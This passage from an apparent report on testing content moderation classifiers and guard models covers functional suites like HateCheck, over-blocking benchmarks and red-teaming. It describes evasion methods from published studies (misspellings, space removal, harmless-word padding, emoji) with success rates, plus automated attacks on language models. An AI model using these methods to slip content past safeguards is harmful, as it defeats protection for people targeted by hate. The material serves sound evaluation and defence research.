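*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective, using more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The texts came from four labelled datasets rather than HateCheck, so the audit doesn't score each ability separately, but several of its experiments address the same questions.

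All five services had trouble with implicit hate, which avoids slurs and threats. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written examples, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts, Microsoft's service 63.9% and Amazon's 51.9%. Perspective's result is partly due to the threshold. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts, and it scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate. On a dataset of human-written implicit hate, Perspective missed 55% and OpenAI's service 53.4%, compared with 25.1% for Amazon's.

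Hartmann and colleagues then changed only the group named in a sentence, much as CheckList's invariance tests do. Naming a minority usually raised the score, which runs from 0 to 1. The effect was largest for terms such as "gay", which scored 0.24 higher on average than their majority counterparts. OpenAI's service was the least affected.

Finally, two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the services' errors on two of the datasets and sorted them by type. Counter speech made up 6% to 9% of wrong flags, depending on the service, and reclaimed terms made up as much as 10% (for OpenAI). Negation made up at most 5%. These figures are shares of all errors, so they also depend on how often each type appears in the datasets. The services could handle negation badly and still have a low share if the datasets contain very few negated threats, which may be the case. A functional suite avoids this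 problem by including a fixed number of cases for each ability.

### Language models as moderators

A general-purpose language model can moderate content if the prompt defines hate speech and asks whether a text meets the definition. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports three such models' results on HateCheck, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. The table compares the results for two of them with Perspective's from December 2020.

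| Harmless cases wrongly flagged (%) | Perspective, 2020 | Llama-3 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter speech that quotes hate | 84.4 | 93.8 | 84.8 |
| Counter speech that refers to hate | 81.6 | 80.5 | 68.9 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 71.6 | 70.7 | 48.3 |
| Negated hate | 96.2 | 37.0 | 22.0 |

Performance on negation improved a great deal. Performance on reclaimed slurs improved for Flan-T5 but not for Llama-3, and both models flagged most counter speech. The third model, Mistral, had a lower rate of wrong flags but missed more hate. It wrongly flagged 76.6% of posts that quote hate to condemn it and 42.1% of posts that condemn hate by referring to it without quoting it, and it missed 42.5% of implicit insults and 39.0% of hateful slurs.

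Some of Llama-3's other errors may come from applying a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck's. It flagged 62.1% of abuse against individuals and 58.9% of abuse against groups such as professions, both of which are labelled non-hateful in HateCheck. A broader definition is a weaker explanation for its errors on counter speech, because few policies would ban a post for condemning an insult.

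All three models are now old. The o3 and Gemini results in *SEAHateCheck* are more recent and point to the same weak spots, but those models have successors too. The strongest models of late 2026 may not share these error rates.

### Blocking harmless prompts

Guard models can make the same kind of mistake as a hate speech classifier that flags counter speech. For example, they might flag a question about how to kill a frozen computer program because of its violent verb. Röttger and others published XSTest in 2024 to find language models that refuse safe requests like this one, but developers of guard models now run their classifiers on it as well. According to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), it consists of 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe ones.

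Published results often give only a single F1 score, which again doesn't show whether a guard missed unsafe prompts or wrongly flagged safe ones. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an F1 of 92.9 for its own guard, ahead of two versions of Meta's Llama Guard. A guard would score 93.0 if it caught all 200 unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 30 of the 250 safe ones (12%). It would also score 93.0 if it missed 26 unsafe prompts and flagged no safe ones.

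*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares seven guard models on XSTest and on OR-Bench, another suite for over-blocking.

| Guard model | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 0.951 | 0.870 |
| OpenGuardrails, 15B | 0.941 | 0.744 |
| SingGuard, 2B | 0.940 | 0.394 |
| Shieldstral 1.0, 3B | 0.922 | 0.377 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 0.920 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 0.916 | 0.341 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 0.754 | 0.549 |

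On XSTest, six of the seven models score within 0.035 of each other. On OR-Bench, the same six range from 0.341 to 0.870. The two suites contain different prompts, so the levels aren't directly comparable, but a developer who looked only at XSTest would think SingGuard and OpenGuardrails were equally good at this. The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro reported the lowest XSTest score for their own model, which makes it less likely that they chose the comparison to flatter it. YuFeng-XGuard's lead may partly reflect its developers' interest in the problem, since *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) includes XSTest and an over-refusal benchmark in its tests.

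### Have the older suites become too easy?

XSTest no longer distinguishes between most of these guards. HateCheck's hateful cases can reveal little about a model like Llama-3, whose highest error rate on any hateful test was 7.8%, but the harmless cases still expose serious faults. Researchers still use the whole suite. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses all 3,728 cases to audit four newer language models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

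High scores on old suites are also suspect because the test files have been public for years and may have ended up in training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that performance dropped when ten guard models were tested on prompts that don't come from public benchmarks, and raises training on the public prompts as a possible explanation. The new prompts may also have been harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the models had seen the old ones.

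### When the correct answer is in dispute

A score also depends on whether the labels are right. Three native speakers checked each case in *Multilingual HateCheck*. In French, at least two disagreed with the expert's label on 21.2% of the cases, compared with 11.5% in Mandarin and 0.7% in Italian. The experts attributed most of these disagreements to annotators who hadn't applied the guidelines, for instance by treating any abuse as hate speech, and they kept every case. They may well be right, but a classifier that always matched the majority of the French annotators would score about 79%. Röttger and colleagues published the annotators' votes, so a developer can check whether a low score comes from the disputed cases.

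Definitions of hate speech also differ between countries. *Multilingual HateCheck* uses one definition for all ten languages, which broadly follows American, British and EU law. For *SEAHateCheck*, local experts consulted each country's own legislation. As a result, people living with HIV are a protected group in the suites for the Philippines and Vietnam but not in the one for Thailand, where vulnerable workers are protected instead. The same insult can therefore have different correct labels in two countries. A language model can adapt if its prompt contains the relevant definition, but a classifier whose definition is fixed by its training data can't. Such a classifier may score low only because it learned another country's definition.

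Labelling a prompt correctly sometimes requires professional knowledge. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test set for guard models with 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law, labelled by experts in those fields. One prompt discussed in the paper is a request for ways to hide large "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request may be an attempt at fraud. Other labels in the wider dataset are more debatable. A request for help with arbitrage betting (placing bets with several bookmakers so as to profit whatever the result) is labelled harmful, although according to the accompanying explanation the practice isn't always illegal. A guard model that allowed this prompt would be marked wrong, even if its operator had no objection to the question.

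## How does red-teaming a classifier work, and how does it differ from functional testing?

Red-teamers use a particular classifier's answers to decide what to write next, while people who write functional tests do not. A claim such as "the red team got past the classifier half the time" therefore means little until we know who attacked it and under what rules.

### The threat model

Security researchers write the rules down in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, may change and can spend.

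The attacker usually wants a false negative. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who wants a classifier to accept hate speech as ordinary speech and can change the text freely as long as it keeps its meaning. Other attackers want a false positive, perhaps to get a rival's harmless posts taken down. A tester may also look for false positives on behalf of users.

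Attackers learn more from a failed attempt when they have more access to the model. An attacker with full access can calculate which words raise the score most. One who sees only scores can still make steady progress by keeping edits that lower the score, say from 0.9 to 0.7, even if the classifier still flags the post. An attacker who sees only a label can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

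Knowing the training data can also help an attacker. One of Gröndahl's attacks padded hateful texts with unrelated words, using either common English words or common words from the harmless part of the classifier's training data. The training words did more damage to all seven classifiers in the study, though often not much more. For one neural network that reads word by word, the F1 for hateful text fell from 0.70 to 0.27 with the common English words and to 0.15 with the training words. For two classifiers that work on short strings of letters, the difference was at most 0.02.

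The permitted changes might be limited to spelling or include a complete rewrite. The budget might be a number of submissions, hours of work or a sum of money.

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) attacked Perspective through its public demonstration website. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at Facebook, asked crowdworkers to get offensive messages past a classifier the researchers had built.

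| | Hosseini and colleagues | Gröndahl and colleagues | Dinan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A low score for an insult | An "ordinary speech" label for hate speech | A "safe" label for an offensive message |
| What the attacker sees | The score | Nothing from the classifier; its training vocabulary in one attack | The label |
| Permitted changes | Spelling and punctuation of a given phrase | Spelling, spacing and added words, by fixed rules | Anything, since the attacker writes the message |
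| Budget | No stated limit | One altered version of each text | Two tries for each point |

A classifier can do well under one of these threat models and badly under another, so we can't rank classifiers by comparing success rates across the three studies.

### Propose, observe, revise

In red-teaming, an attacker proposes an input, looks at the classifier's verdict, revises the input and tries again until something gets through or the budget runs out. Someone then has to check that a human reader would still give the final text its intended label.

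Hosseini's team followed this loop in February 2017 with nine sample phrases from the Perspective website, all of them insults about climate change, Brexit or the American election. They altered the spelling or punctuation of the offensive words, checked the new score and kept trying until it dropped. The phrases' toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%.

Nine phrases are enough to prove that a weakness exists, but not to estimate how common it is, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts each phrase took. The researchers varied the type of alteration for demonstration and did not look for the most damaging one, so lower scores may have been possible. Perhaps most importantly, they observed that an alteration that disguised a word in one phrase tended to disguise it in others too. An attacker could therefore build a dictionary of disguised words and use it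 on new posts with hardly any further searching.

In Gröndahl's attacks, software made one altered version of each hateful text without using feedback from the classifier, which makes the study closer to a functional test with unusually difficult cases. Performance still fell sharply. Five of the seven classifiers looked up whole words in a vocabulary, which usually doesn't include misspelt words. Replacing letters with similar-looking numbers reduced these classifiers' F1 on hateful text to between 0.00 and 0.19. Removing the spaces turned each text into a single unknown word and reduced their F1 to 0.01 or less. The two letter-based classifiers could still recognise fragments of words, and their F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.54 and 0.56 when the spaces were removed.

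An attacker who could see the results would have picked a different method for each classifier. Adding spaces inside words had no effect on the letter-based classifiers, but padding the text with harmless words reduced their F1 to below 0.51. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this weakness to the way a classifier weighs all the words in a text against each other, even though a hateful sentence stays hateful however many pleasant words follow it.

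### Why someone has to check the label

If an attacker edits a threat until nobody would recognise it as a threat, the classifier is right to let it through. Counting such texts as successes inflates the attack's success rate. In the extreme case, a program could reach a 100% success rate by replacing every hateful post with a remark about the weather.

The inflation is hard to avoid because searching for mistakes also selects for texts that have lost their original meaning. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) measured this with a sentiment classifier. Participants tried to fool the classifier by changing words in a text, and other people judged whether the sentiment had survived. The sentiment survived in 90% of the edits that failed to fool the classifier but in only 58% of those that succeeded. When the instructions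 required participants to preserve the sentiment and naturalness of the text, their success rate dropped to 49%.

One remedy is to report what *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the "real" attack success rate, which counts an attack only if human readers say that the text kept its meaning. If a program gets altered versions of 80 out of 100 hateful posts past a classifier, but readers find that only half of those 80 still say the same thing, the real success rate is 40%.

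The wording of the question put to readers also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. It recommends asking readers to rate from 1 to 5 whether the meaning is preserved. HateCheck's contrast cases illustrate the problem with similarity, since "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants" share two of their three words and an automatic check based on shared words would treat them as near-equivalents.

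Some automated attacks preserve the original label more often. *TaeBench* (2024) collected 936,742 machine-made attacks on toxicity classifiers and kept about 28% of them after quality filtering. Human annotators read samples of 200 and judged 88.5% of the unfiltered texts to be toxic, compared with 94.2% of the filtered ones. By that estimate, most of the discarded texts were still toxic, and the filter removed them for other reasons.

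The early evasion studies checked labels only lightly. Gröndahl's team used no human readers and relied on psychological research showing that people cope well with swapped letters in the middle of a word and with numbers in place of letters. They conceded that removing spaces makes a text noticeably harder to read, but argued that an attacker would accept this if readers could still work out the message. In Dinan's study, the crowdworkers who wrote the messages also decided whether they were offensive. The researchers found the collected messages clearly offensive, but a worker who stretched the definition could still have scored points. In *Learning from the Worst*, a four-round study of hate speech, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had a second annotator check entries and threw out 385 from the first round as entirely wrong.

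### Who does the searching

Crowdworkers are cheap and numerous, but they need a simple task. Dinan's team defined an offensive message as one that wouldn't be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers could earn up to five points per round, though the points had no cash value. The screen showed the classifier's verdict after each message, and a worker who failed could try once more for the same point.

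Trained annotators can apply a detailed policy and pursue a weakness over weeks, but they also learn to game the scoring system. Some of Vidgen's annotators found a sentence that fooled the classifier and resubmitted it with other target groups, partly to raise their success rate, until the organisers banned the practice.

Outside experts contribute knowledge that the developer lacks, and they have less reason to be lenient with the product. Hosseini's group at the University of Washington needed only a public web page. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) of New York University similarly tested a newer version of Perspective with a set of adversarial texts they had written, and found serious shortcomings in several categories of toxicity. Without the developer's help, however, outsiders can usually see only scores or labels and can't tell whether the platform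 has other defences behind the classifier.

Programs can search for attacks on a much larger scale than people can. Dinan's crowdworkers produced 1,000 successful messages in each round, while the searches behind *TaeBench* produced over 900,000. Many programs edit an existing text word by word or letter by letter. Newer ones use a language model to write the attacks, a method developers now use against AI models and their safeguards.

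Running more automated attacks doesn't guarantee variety, and a thousand successes may all come from one fault. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in attacks on language models. An attacking model rewarded only for success finds one trick and repeats it almost word for word. Simply asking a language model for attacks produces variety, but few of the attacks succeed. The OpenAI team therefore generated a wide range of goals first, then trained the attacker to achieve them, with a reward for attacks that differed in style from its earlier ones.

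That system attacks language models, and in some experiments half of the success reward comes from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which judges whether the model's answer is unsafe. When the classifier is the target, it can't also be the judge, so the program needs a separate check on whether the text is harmful. Any error in that check becomes a false success.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

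Suppose a developer has n test cases. Case *i* has text xᵢ and correct label yᵢ, and f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to text x. A functional test measures average accuracy on the cases as written:

average accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

The square brackets count as 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. An attack concerns a larger collection of texts. Let V(xᵢ) be the set of all variants of xᵢ that the threat model permits and that keep the label yᵢ, including xᵢ itself. Then:

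worst-case accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in V(xᵢ)]

Worst-case accuracy counts a case as correct only if the classifier labels every variant correctly, so it can never exceed average accuracy on the same cases. A classifier could label 99% of all variants correctly and still have a worst-case accuracy of zero if it mislabelled at least one variant of every case.

Nobody can usually compute the worst case for text, because V is too large. HateCheck's cases average about 48 characters. A text of that length has 47 gaps between characters, so an attacker who can only insert single spaces into those gaps has about 140 trillion variants to choose from, although many would be unreadable. Red-teamers test a tiny part of this set. Finding a mislabelled variant proves that the classifier fails on that case, but if they find none, a better search still might. The accuracy that remains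 after an attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

### Twenty tries

Repeated attempts make a small error rate much more serious. Say that a classifier catches 95% of the altered versions of a threat, and that its errors on different versions are independent. The chance that at least one of k versions gets through is:

P = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

For 20 tries, this gives 1 − 0.36, or 64%. The attacker reaches even odds at the 14th try.

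| Share of variants caught | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

Real errors are seldom independent. A classifier that recognises one misspelling of a slur will probably recognise many others. Suppose it catches every variant of 95% of threats and no variant of the other 5%. It still catches 95% of variants overall, but an attacker with a random threat has a 5% chance of success, whether they try once or 20 times. In a less extreme case, the classifier catches all variants of half the threats and 90% of the variants of the other half. The average is again 95%, and an attacker who tries 20 variants has a 44% chance of getting at least one through. Correlation between variants of the same text always keeps this chance below the 64% that independent errors would give.

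Feedback raises an attacker's chance of success, because each verdict helps them choose the next variant. If the first try had a 5% chance of success and each failure raised the next try's chance by one percentage point, the attacker would have a 96% chance of succeeding within 20 tries.

Correlation between different texts also helps the attacker. The disguises that Hosseini's team found for individual words worked across phrases, so a second post would take far fewer tries than the first. Their paper suggests temporarily blocking users after several failed attempts, which would reduce k, the number of tries. At a catch rate of 95%, a limit of five tries would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 23%, if the attacker can't open another account.

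### What the attack figures count

Researchers report the results of red-teaming in several ways, and the differences can be large. The model error rate, as Vidgen and colleagues use the term, is the share of the attackers' inputs that the classifier mislabels:

model error rate = mislabelled inputs ÷ all inputs submitted

The attack success rate uses targets as the denominator. A target might be a given hateful post to disguise or a point to win:

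attack success rate = targets with at least one mislabelled input ÷ all targets attempted

If an attacker needs ten tries to get each of five posts past the classifier, the attacker's success rate is 100% but the model's error rate is 10%. Dinan's study provides real data for comparing the two measures. The first column below is the share of messages that the classifier marked as safe. The second is the share of points that workers won within two tries, which I calculated from their average scores of 4.56, 2.56 and 1.6 out of 5.

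| Round | Messages marked safe | Points won within two tries | Expected from two independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 91.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 51.2% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 18.3% | 32.0% | 33.3% |

The workers did slightly worse than we would expect if their tries were independent. One plausible reason is that they differed in skill, so a worker who failed once was more likely to fail again, and a single round of feedback wasn't enough to offset this. The gaps are too small to support a much stronger conclusion.

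The rates fell because the newer classifiers were harder to beat. Between rounds, Dinan's team retrained the classifier on the messages that had beaten it, and from the second round a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. The original alone would have let through 76% of messages in the second round and 83% in the third, so the workers had not become worse at fooling it. Without the original as a fixed comparison, a drop in the error rate could equally have meant that the workers had become bored.

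Reports of attack success rates also need to state which posts the rate covers. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 hateful posts before an attack, and the attacker then disguises 45 of those 90 well enough to evade it. The attack success rate is 50% of the posts the classifier originally caught. Recall after the attack is 45%, because the classifier misses those 45 posts as well as the ten it missed before. A report that gives only one of these numbers should say which.

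Neither rate measures how much work the attacker had to do. Testers measure that by counting the queries or the time until the classifier first fails. If attempts are independent and the classifier catches 95% of them, the attacker needs 20 queries on average to succeed. In practice, some searches end without success, and averaging only the successful ones makes the attack look easier than it was. Reporting the success rate at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, is more informative.

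### How the two methods compare

| | Functional testing | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Even across the listed abilities, with nothing outside the list | Deep where the attackers looked, unknown elsewhere |
| Repeatability | Anyone can rerun the same cases | Another team may get a different result |
| Cost | Mostly in writing the suite | Recurs with each new search |
| Clarity of labels | Annotators check cases in advance | Someone must check each success afterwards |
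| Unknown failures | Only by accident | The main purpose |
| False positives | Harmless cases are part of a good suite | Depends on the attackers' goal |

HateCheck took about three weeks to write, and ten annotators then worked on it for two weeks. Anyone can now run it on another classifier by submitting 3,728 queries. Vidgen's team employed 20 annotators on flexible hours over four months, also at £16 an hour, and needed a website that could return verdicts quickly. They collected more than ten times as many texts, so each text did not necessarily cost more. But those texts record attacks on particular classifiers, and testing a new classifier against determined people means hiring annotators again.

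Red-teaming finds failures that nobody had listed. Dinan's team compared 100 messages from the first round, written to beat a classifier, with 100 from workers who had simply written something offensive. Without being told to, the workers trying to beat the classifier avoided profanity, which appeared in 13% of the ordinary messages and none of theirs. They also, again without instruction, used more figurative language (19% of messages, compared with 11%) and more negation (23%, compared with 12%).

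The researchers then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. The average score against the best classifier from the earlier rounds went back up from 1.6 to 2.89 out of 5. The table above stops at round three because the paper's figure for single messages in this round, 76.8%, is hard to reconcile with that score. Workers had found that a reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless or vicious depending on the question before it. HateCheck can't include such a case because its designers restricted it to single texts.

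Red-teamers often neglect false positives because most threat models begin with someone who wants to post something harmful. The early studies looked at them briefly. When Hosseini's team negated the same nine insults, for example to say that someone was not stupid, Perspective still scored them between 65% and 84%. Gröndahl's team added a swear word to four harmless sentences, such as a compliment about food, and their scores rose from 0.06 or less to between 0.68 and 0.85.

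The researchers also ran five classifiers on tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four of them wrongly flagged most of the tweets. The fifth left 89% unflagged and would have ranked first in a test that measured only false positives. However, over 40% of the words were missing from its vocabulary, and it treated unknown words as a sign of harmless text. This also made it easy to evade, and its F1 on hateful text fell from 0.69 to 0.03 when numbers replaced letters.

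*TaeBench* includes a systematic search for harmless texts that classifiers flag. The search produced 102,667 raw examples, and according to the paper, these seem harder to find than toxic texts that classifiers miss. The counts from the two searches support this only if both started from similar numbers of texts.

### From attack to fixed case

The two methods inform each other. Röttger and colleagues list the origin of every test in HateCheck, and several draw on the early evasion studies. For the swapped-letter test, HateCheck cites both Hosseini's and Gröndahl's work. The tests for missing and added spaces come from Gröndahl's attacks, with support from the interviews. The other two spelling tests, for missing letters and for numbers in place of letters, are based on interviews and other research, although Gröndahl's team had also used number substitution as an attack. HateCheck also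 cites Hosseini's and Dinan's findings for the negation tests.

Turning an attack into a fixed test case makes it repeatable, but the test case may be weaker than the original attack. HateCheck's published example of missing spaces joins two words, while Gröndahl's software removed all the spaces from a text. The test case also can't change after a developer corrects the particular fault it tests for.

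When Gröndahl's team resubmitted Hosseini's nine altered phrases to Perspective in 2018, Google had updated the system, and eight of the nine now scored above 0.5. Perspective would have scored 89% on a functional test built from those phrases, using the same 0.5 threshold that Röttger's team later used. The researchers then tried a new combination on the nine original insults, changing the word boundaries and adding one friendly word. Every score fell to 0.37 or lower, within the range that Perspective labelled "unlikely to be considered toxic".

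## Does passing functional tests show that a classifier withstands deliberate attack?

Passing functional tests does not show that a classifier withstands deliberate attack, and Röttger and colleagues never claimed that their test suite, HateCheck, could show this. They would consider it a misuse of the suite to cite high scores as proof of more than the absence of particular faults. They recommend using HateCheck to supplement tests on real hate speech.

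High scores could still be a useful hint if classifiers that do well on functional tests also tend to be harder to fool. Two studies from 2021 measured functional scores and resistance to attack on the same classifiers, and both improved over the course of each study. But a classifier that correctly labelled 95% of HateCheck's hateful cases still missed nearly a third of the hateful texts that people wrote to fool it.

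### What a perfect score can rule out

The phrase "negative predictive power" comes from Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They discuss a model's decision boundary, which for a moderation classifier is the line between the texts it labels hateful and those it labels harmless. A set of contrast cases checks this line at a few points close to one original text. If the classifier gets a case wrong, the line is in the wrong place at that point, but even if it gets every case right, the line may still be wrong between the points, because annotators can't label every possible nearby text. Gardner and colleagues add that ordinary test sets and collections of attacks have the same limit.

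A perfect score gives a statistical upper limit on a classifier's error rate only if the test cases are a random sample. If a classifier labelled 140 independent, randomly chosen texts correctly, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on texts from the same source was below about 2%. HateCheck's test for strong dislike of a group has 140 cases, made from 20 templates with seven versions each. If all seven versions of a template always get the same result, the test provides only 20 independent observations, and the limit rises to about 14%.

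Even that limit would apply only to sentences like those in HateCheck. Attackers can use any other sentence and keep the ones that work, so they can still find errors to exploit when the average error rate is low.

HateCheck also doesn't combine its tests. Its 18 hateful tests could form 153 pairs, such as a slur with added profanity, and an attacker can try any of them. The cases are public, so an attacker can look up which weaknesses a careful developer has probably already fixed. Because the cases never change, they can't cover slang that appeared after they were written.

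A classifier's score on a functional test can overstate its ability even when nobody is attacking it. When Jin and colleagues tested HateBERT on cases written by a language model, its accuracy fell furthest on hate phrased as a question, hate that negates something positive, and hate that only becomes clear from a pronoun in a later clause. It had scored above 90% on most of these categories in HateCheck. Some of the new cases had doubtful labels, but probably too few to explain gaps of up to 30 points. The language model had no information about HateBERT's answers, so a person who did could presumably have written cases that lowered its accuracy further.

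### Four rounds of attack and retraining

Vidgen and colleagues had annotators attack a series of classifiers and ran each classifier on HateCheck. The first, M1, was a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, trained on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets. Annotators wrote hateful and harmless texts, submitted them and saw immediately whether M1 had mislabelled them. The researchers then added the new texts to the training data and trained M2, which the annotators attacked in the next round. They repeated this until they had attacked four models. Between September 2020 and January 2021, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 texts, of which 54% were hateful.

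The annotators' instructions changed each round. In round one, they used their own ideas and any weaknesses they discovered. In round two, the researchers gave them a list of 22 types of text that earlier studies had found difficult for classifiers. In round three, the annotators looked for real hateful posts and adapted them. In round four, each annotator focused on one target group and studied forums where people attack that group.

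From round two onwards, half of the entries were contrast cases, which annotators wrote without seeing the model's verdict.

| Round | Target | Model error rate, all entries | Hateful entries let through | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | M2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | M3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | M4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The paper's text and table disagree about which error rates are for hateful entries and which are for harmless ones in rounds one and four. The table above follows the paper's table, which is almost certainly right. Round one had 7,197 hateful entries and 3,960 harmless ones, and only the table's labels give an overall error rate of 54.7%. Round four had equal numbers of each, so swapping the labels wouldn't change the overall rate, but the error rates for each type of hate average about 32%, which matches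 the table's figure for hateful entries.

Across the same four models, accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%. M4 correctly classified 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones, whereas Perspective had correctly classified only 48% of the harmless ones. M4 therefore avoided most of the faults that HateCheck was built to expose.

In round four, M4 missed 31.7% of the hateful entries that annotators tried to get past it, more than six times the share it missed on HateCheck.

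M4 was weakest on the types of hate for which HateCheck has the fewest tests. In round four, it missed 18.3% of threats, for which HateCheck has two tests. It missed 44.5% of what the researchers call animosity, which is abuse that a writer implies or expresses subtly. HateCheck has one test for implicit insults. M4 also missed 49.2% of entries that praised or defended hateful organisations, people or events, although there were only 62 of these. HateCheck has no tests for support of hateful organisations.

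Missing topics are only part of the explanation, however. HateCheck covers threats, but M4 still missed nearly one in five threats. The missed threats may have differed from HateCheck's short template sentences in wording, length or some combination of features that no single test isolates.

### Did both scores improve for the same reason?

If the same training made the models better at HateCheck and harder to fool, a rising functional score would be some evidence of growing resistance to attack. The overall figures fit this idea, but individual models' results fit it less well.

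Error rates from different rounds are hard to compare because the annotators wrote new texts each time. A fairer comparison uses the test set that Vidgen's team set aside from round four, since none of the four models had trained on entries from that round. The later models handled these attacks better. M1 and M2 both had a macro F1 of 60.9, while M3 scored 74.8 and M4 scored 76.0. The annotators had written these entries to fool M4, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to M4.

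But M2 had improved a great deal on HateCheck without improving on these attacks. It labelled 91% of the hateful cases and 67% of the harmless ones correctly, or about 84% overall, compared with 60% for M1. M2 did worse than M1 on the harmless cases, so part of this gain came from flagging more. On the test set from round three, which neither model had trained on, macro F1 fell from 66.1 to 62.9. A developer who saw only the 24-point rise on HateCheck could not have known about this drop.

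The two measures agree better on the change from M2 to M4, with most of the improvement on harmless texts in both. On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 67% to 93% on harmless cases and from 91% to 95% on hateful ones. Under attack, the share of harmless entries that the target flagged fell from 38.9% to 23.7%, while the share of hateful entries it let through rose from 29.7% to 31.7%. The contrast cases in the training data are a likely shared cause, because many of them are harmless texts that closely resemble hateful ones.

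One possible reason hateful entries got through just as often in round four as in round two is that the attacks had become subtler. Animosity made up 15% of the hateful entries in round two and 29% in round four. With round two's mix of types, M4 would have missed about 28.8% of the hateful entries if its error rate for each type had stayed the same, nearly matching M2's 29.7%. The changing mix therefore explains the small rise, but M4 would not have done much better than M2 without it. The attacks may also have become harder to detect within each type.

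Vidgen's team argues that the models improved more than the falling error rate suggests, because the annotators gained experience over the four months. Two other changes make the error rate harder to interpret. Half of the annotators joined only for the final four weeks, so not everyone in round four had been practising since round one. From round three, annotators were also banned from resubmitting a successful sentence with other target groups, which would have lowered the error rate even if the models had stayed the same.

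The error rates for rounds two to four also average over all entries, including the contrast cases written without feedback. Entries whose writers could see the model's answers may therefore have fooled the model more often than these averages suggest.

Some of M4's apparent misses may also reflect disagreement about what counts as hate. Annotators' agreement on original entries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.815 in round two but 0.55 in round three and 0.52 in round four. The labels are probably better than 0.52 implies, because experts reviewed the disputed entries and the calculation counts entries that annotators flagged as unrealistic as disagreements. But HateCheck contains only cases with almost undisputed labels, so part of the gap between M4's 5% and 31.7% may come from HateCheck's clearer labels.

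### How independent was HateCheck?

HateCheck was also a less independent check on these models than it seems. Vidgen and Waseem, two of the four researchers who ran the attack study, had helped design HateCheck. The study's round-two list for annotators includes counter speech, negation, rhetorical questions, harmless profanity, extra spaces between letters, and abuse aimed at objects or individuals, and HateCheck has tests for all of these.

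The researchers also tried several ways of weighting the data and settled on repeating the round-two entries 100 times for M3, so these made up well over half of its training data. M4 used the same mixture plus the round-three entries. Both models were therefore trained heavily on texts that resembled HateCheck's cases, though annotators had written them for a different purpose.

Direct copying can explain little of M4's 35-point rise on HateCheck. Vidgen's team found no exact matches between their dataset and HateCheck, and only 21 matches after ignoring capital letters and punctuation. Those matches make up 0.05% of the dataset and 0.6% of HateCheck, so even if M4 answered all 21 cases correctly because of the overlap, this would explain only about half a point of the rise. Test cases that are similar but not copied could explain far more, a risk the team acknowledges.

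### A new kind of attack

A stronger test is to attack a classifier in a way that neither its training data nor HateCheck covers. *HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) did this with emoji. It started with R5-T, a classifier based on the newer language model DeBERTa and trained on the data from all four of Vidgen's rounds. R5-T scored 95.6% on HateCheck and had an F1 of 0.85 on held-out attacks from those rounds. By either standard, it looked like one of the most robust hate speech classifiers of its time.

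Kirk's team wrote a second functional suite, HatemojiCheck, based on earlier research and a close reading of 3,295 tweets. It has seven tests for hateful uses of emoji.

| Test | How the writer uses the emoji | Hateful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verb swap | To replace a violent verb | 300 |
| Identity swap | To replace the name of the target group | 120 |
| Descriptor swap | To replace an insult or an expression of disgust | 260 |
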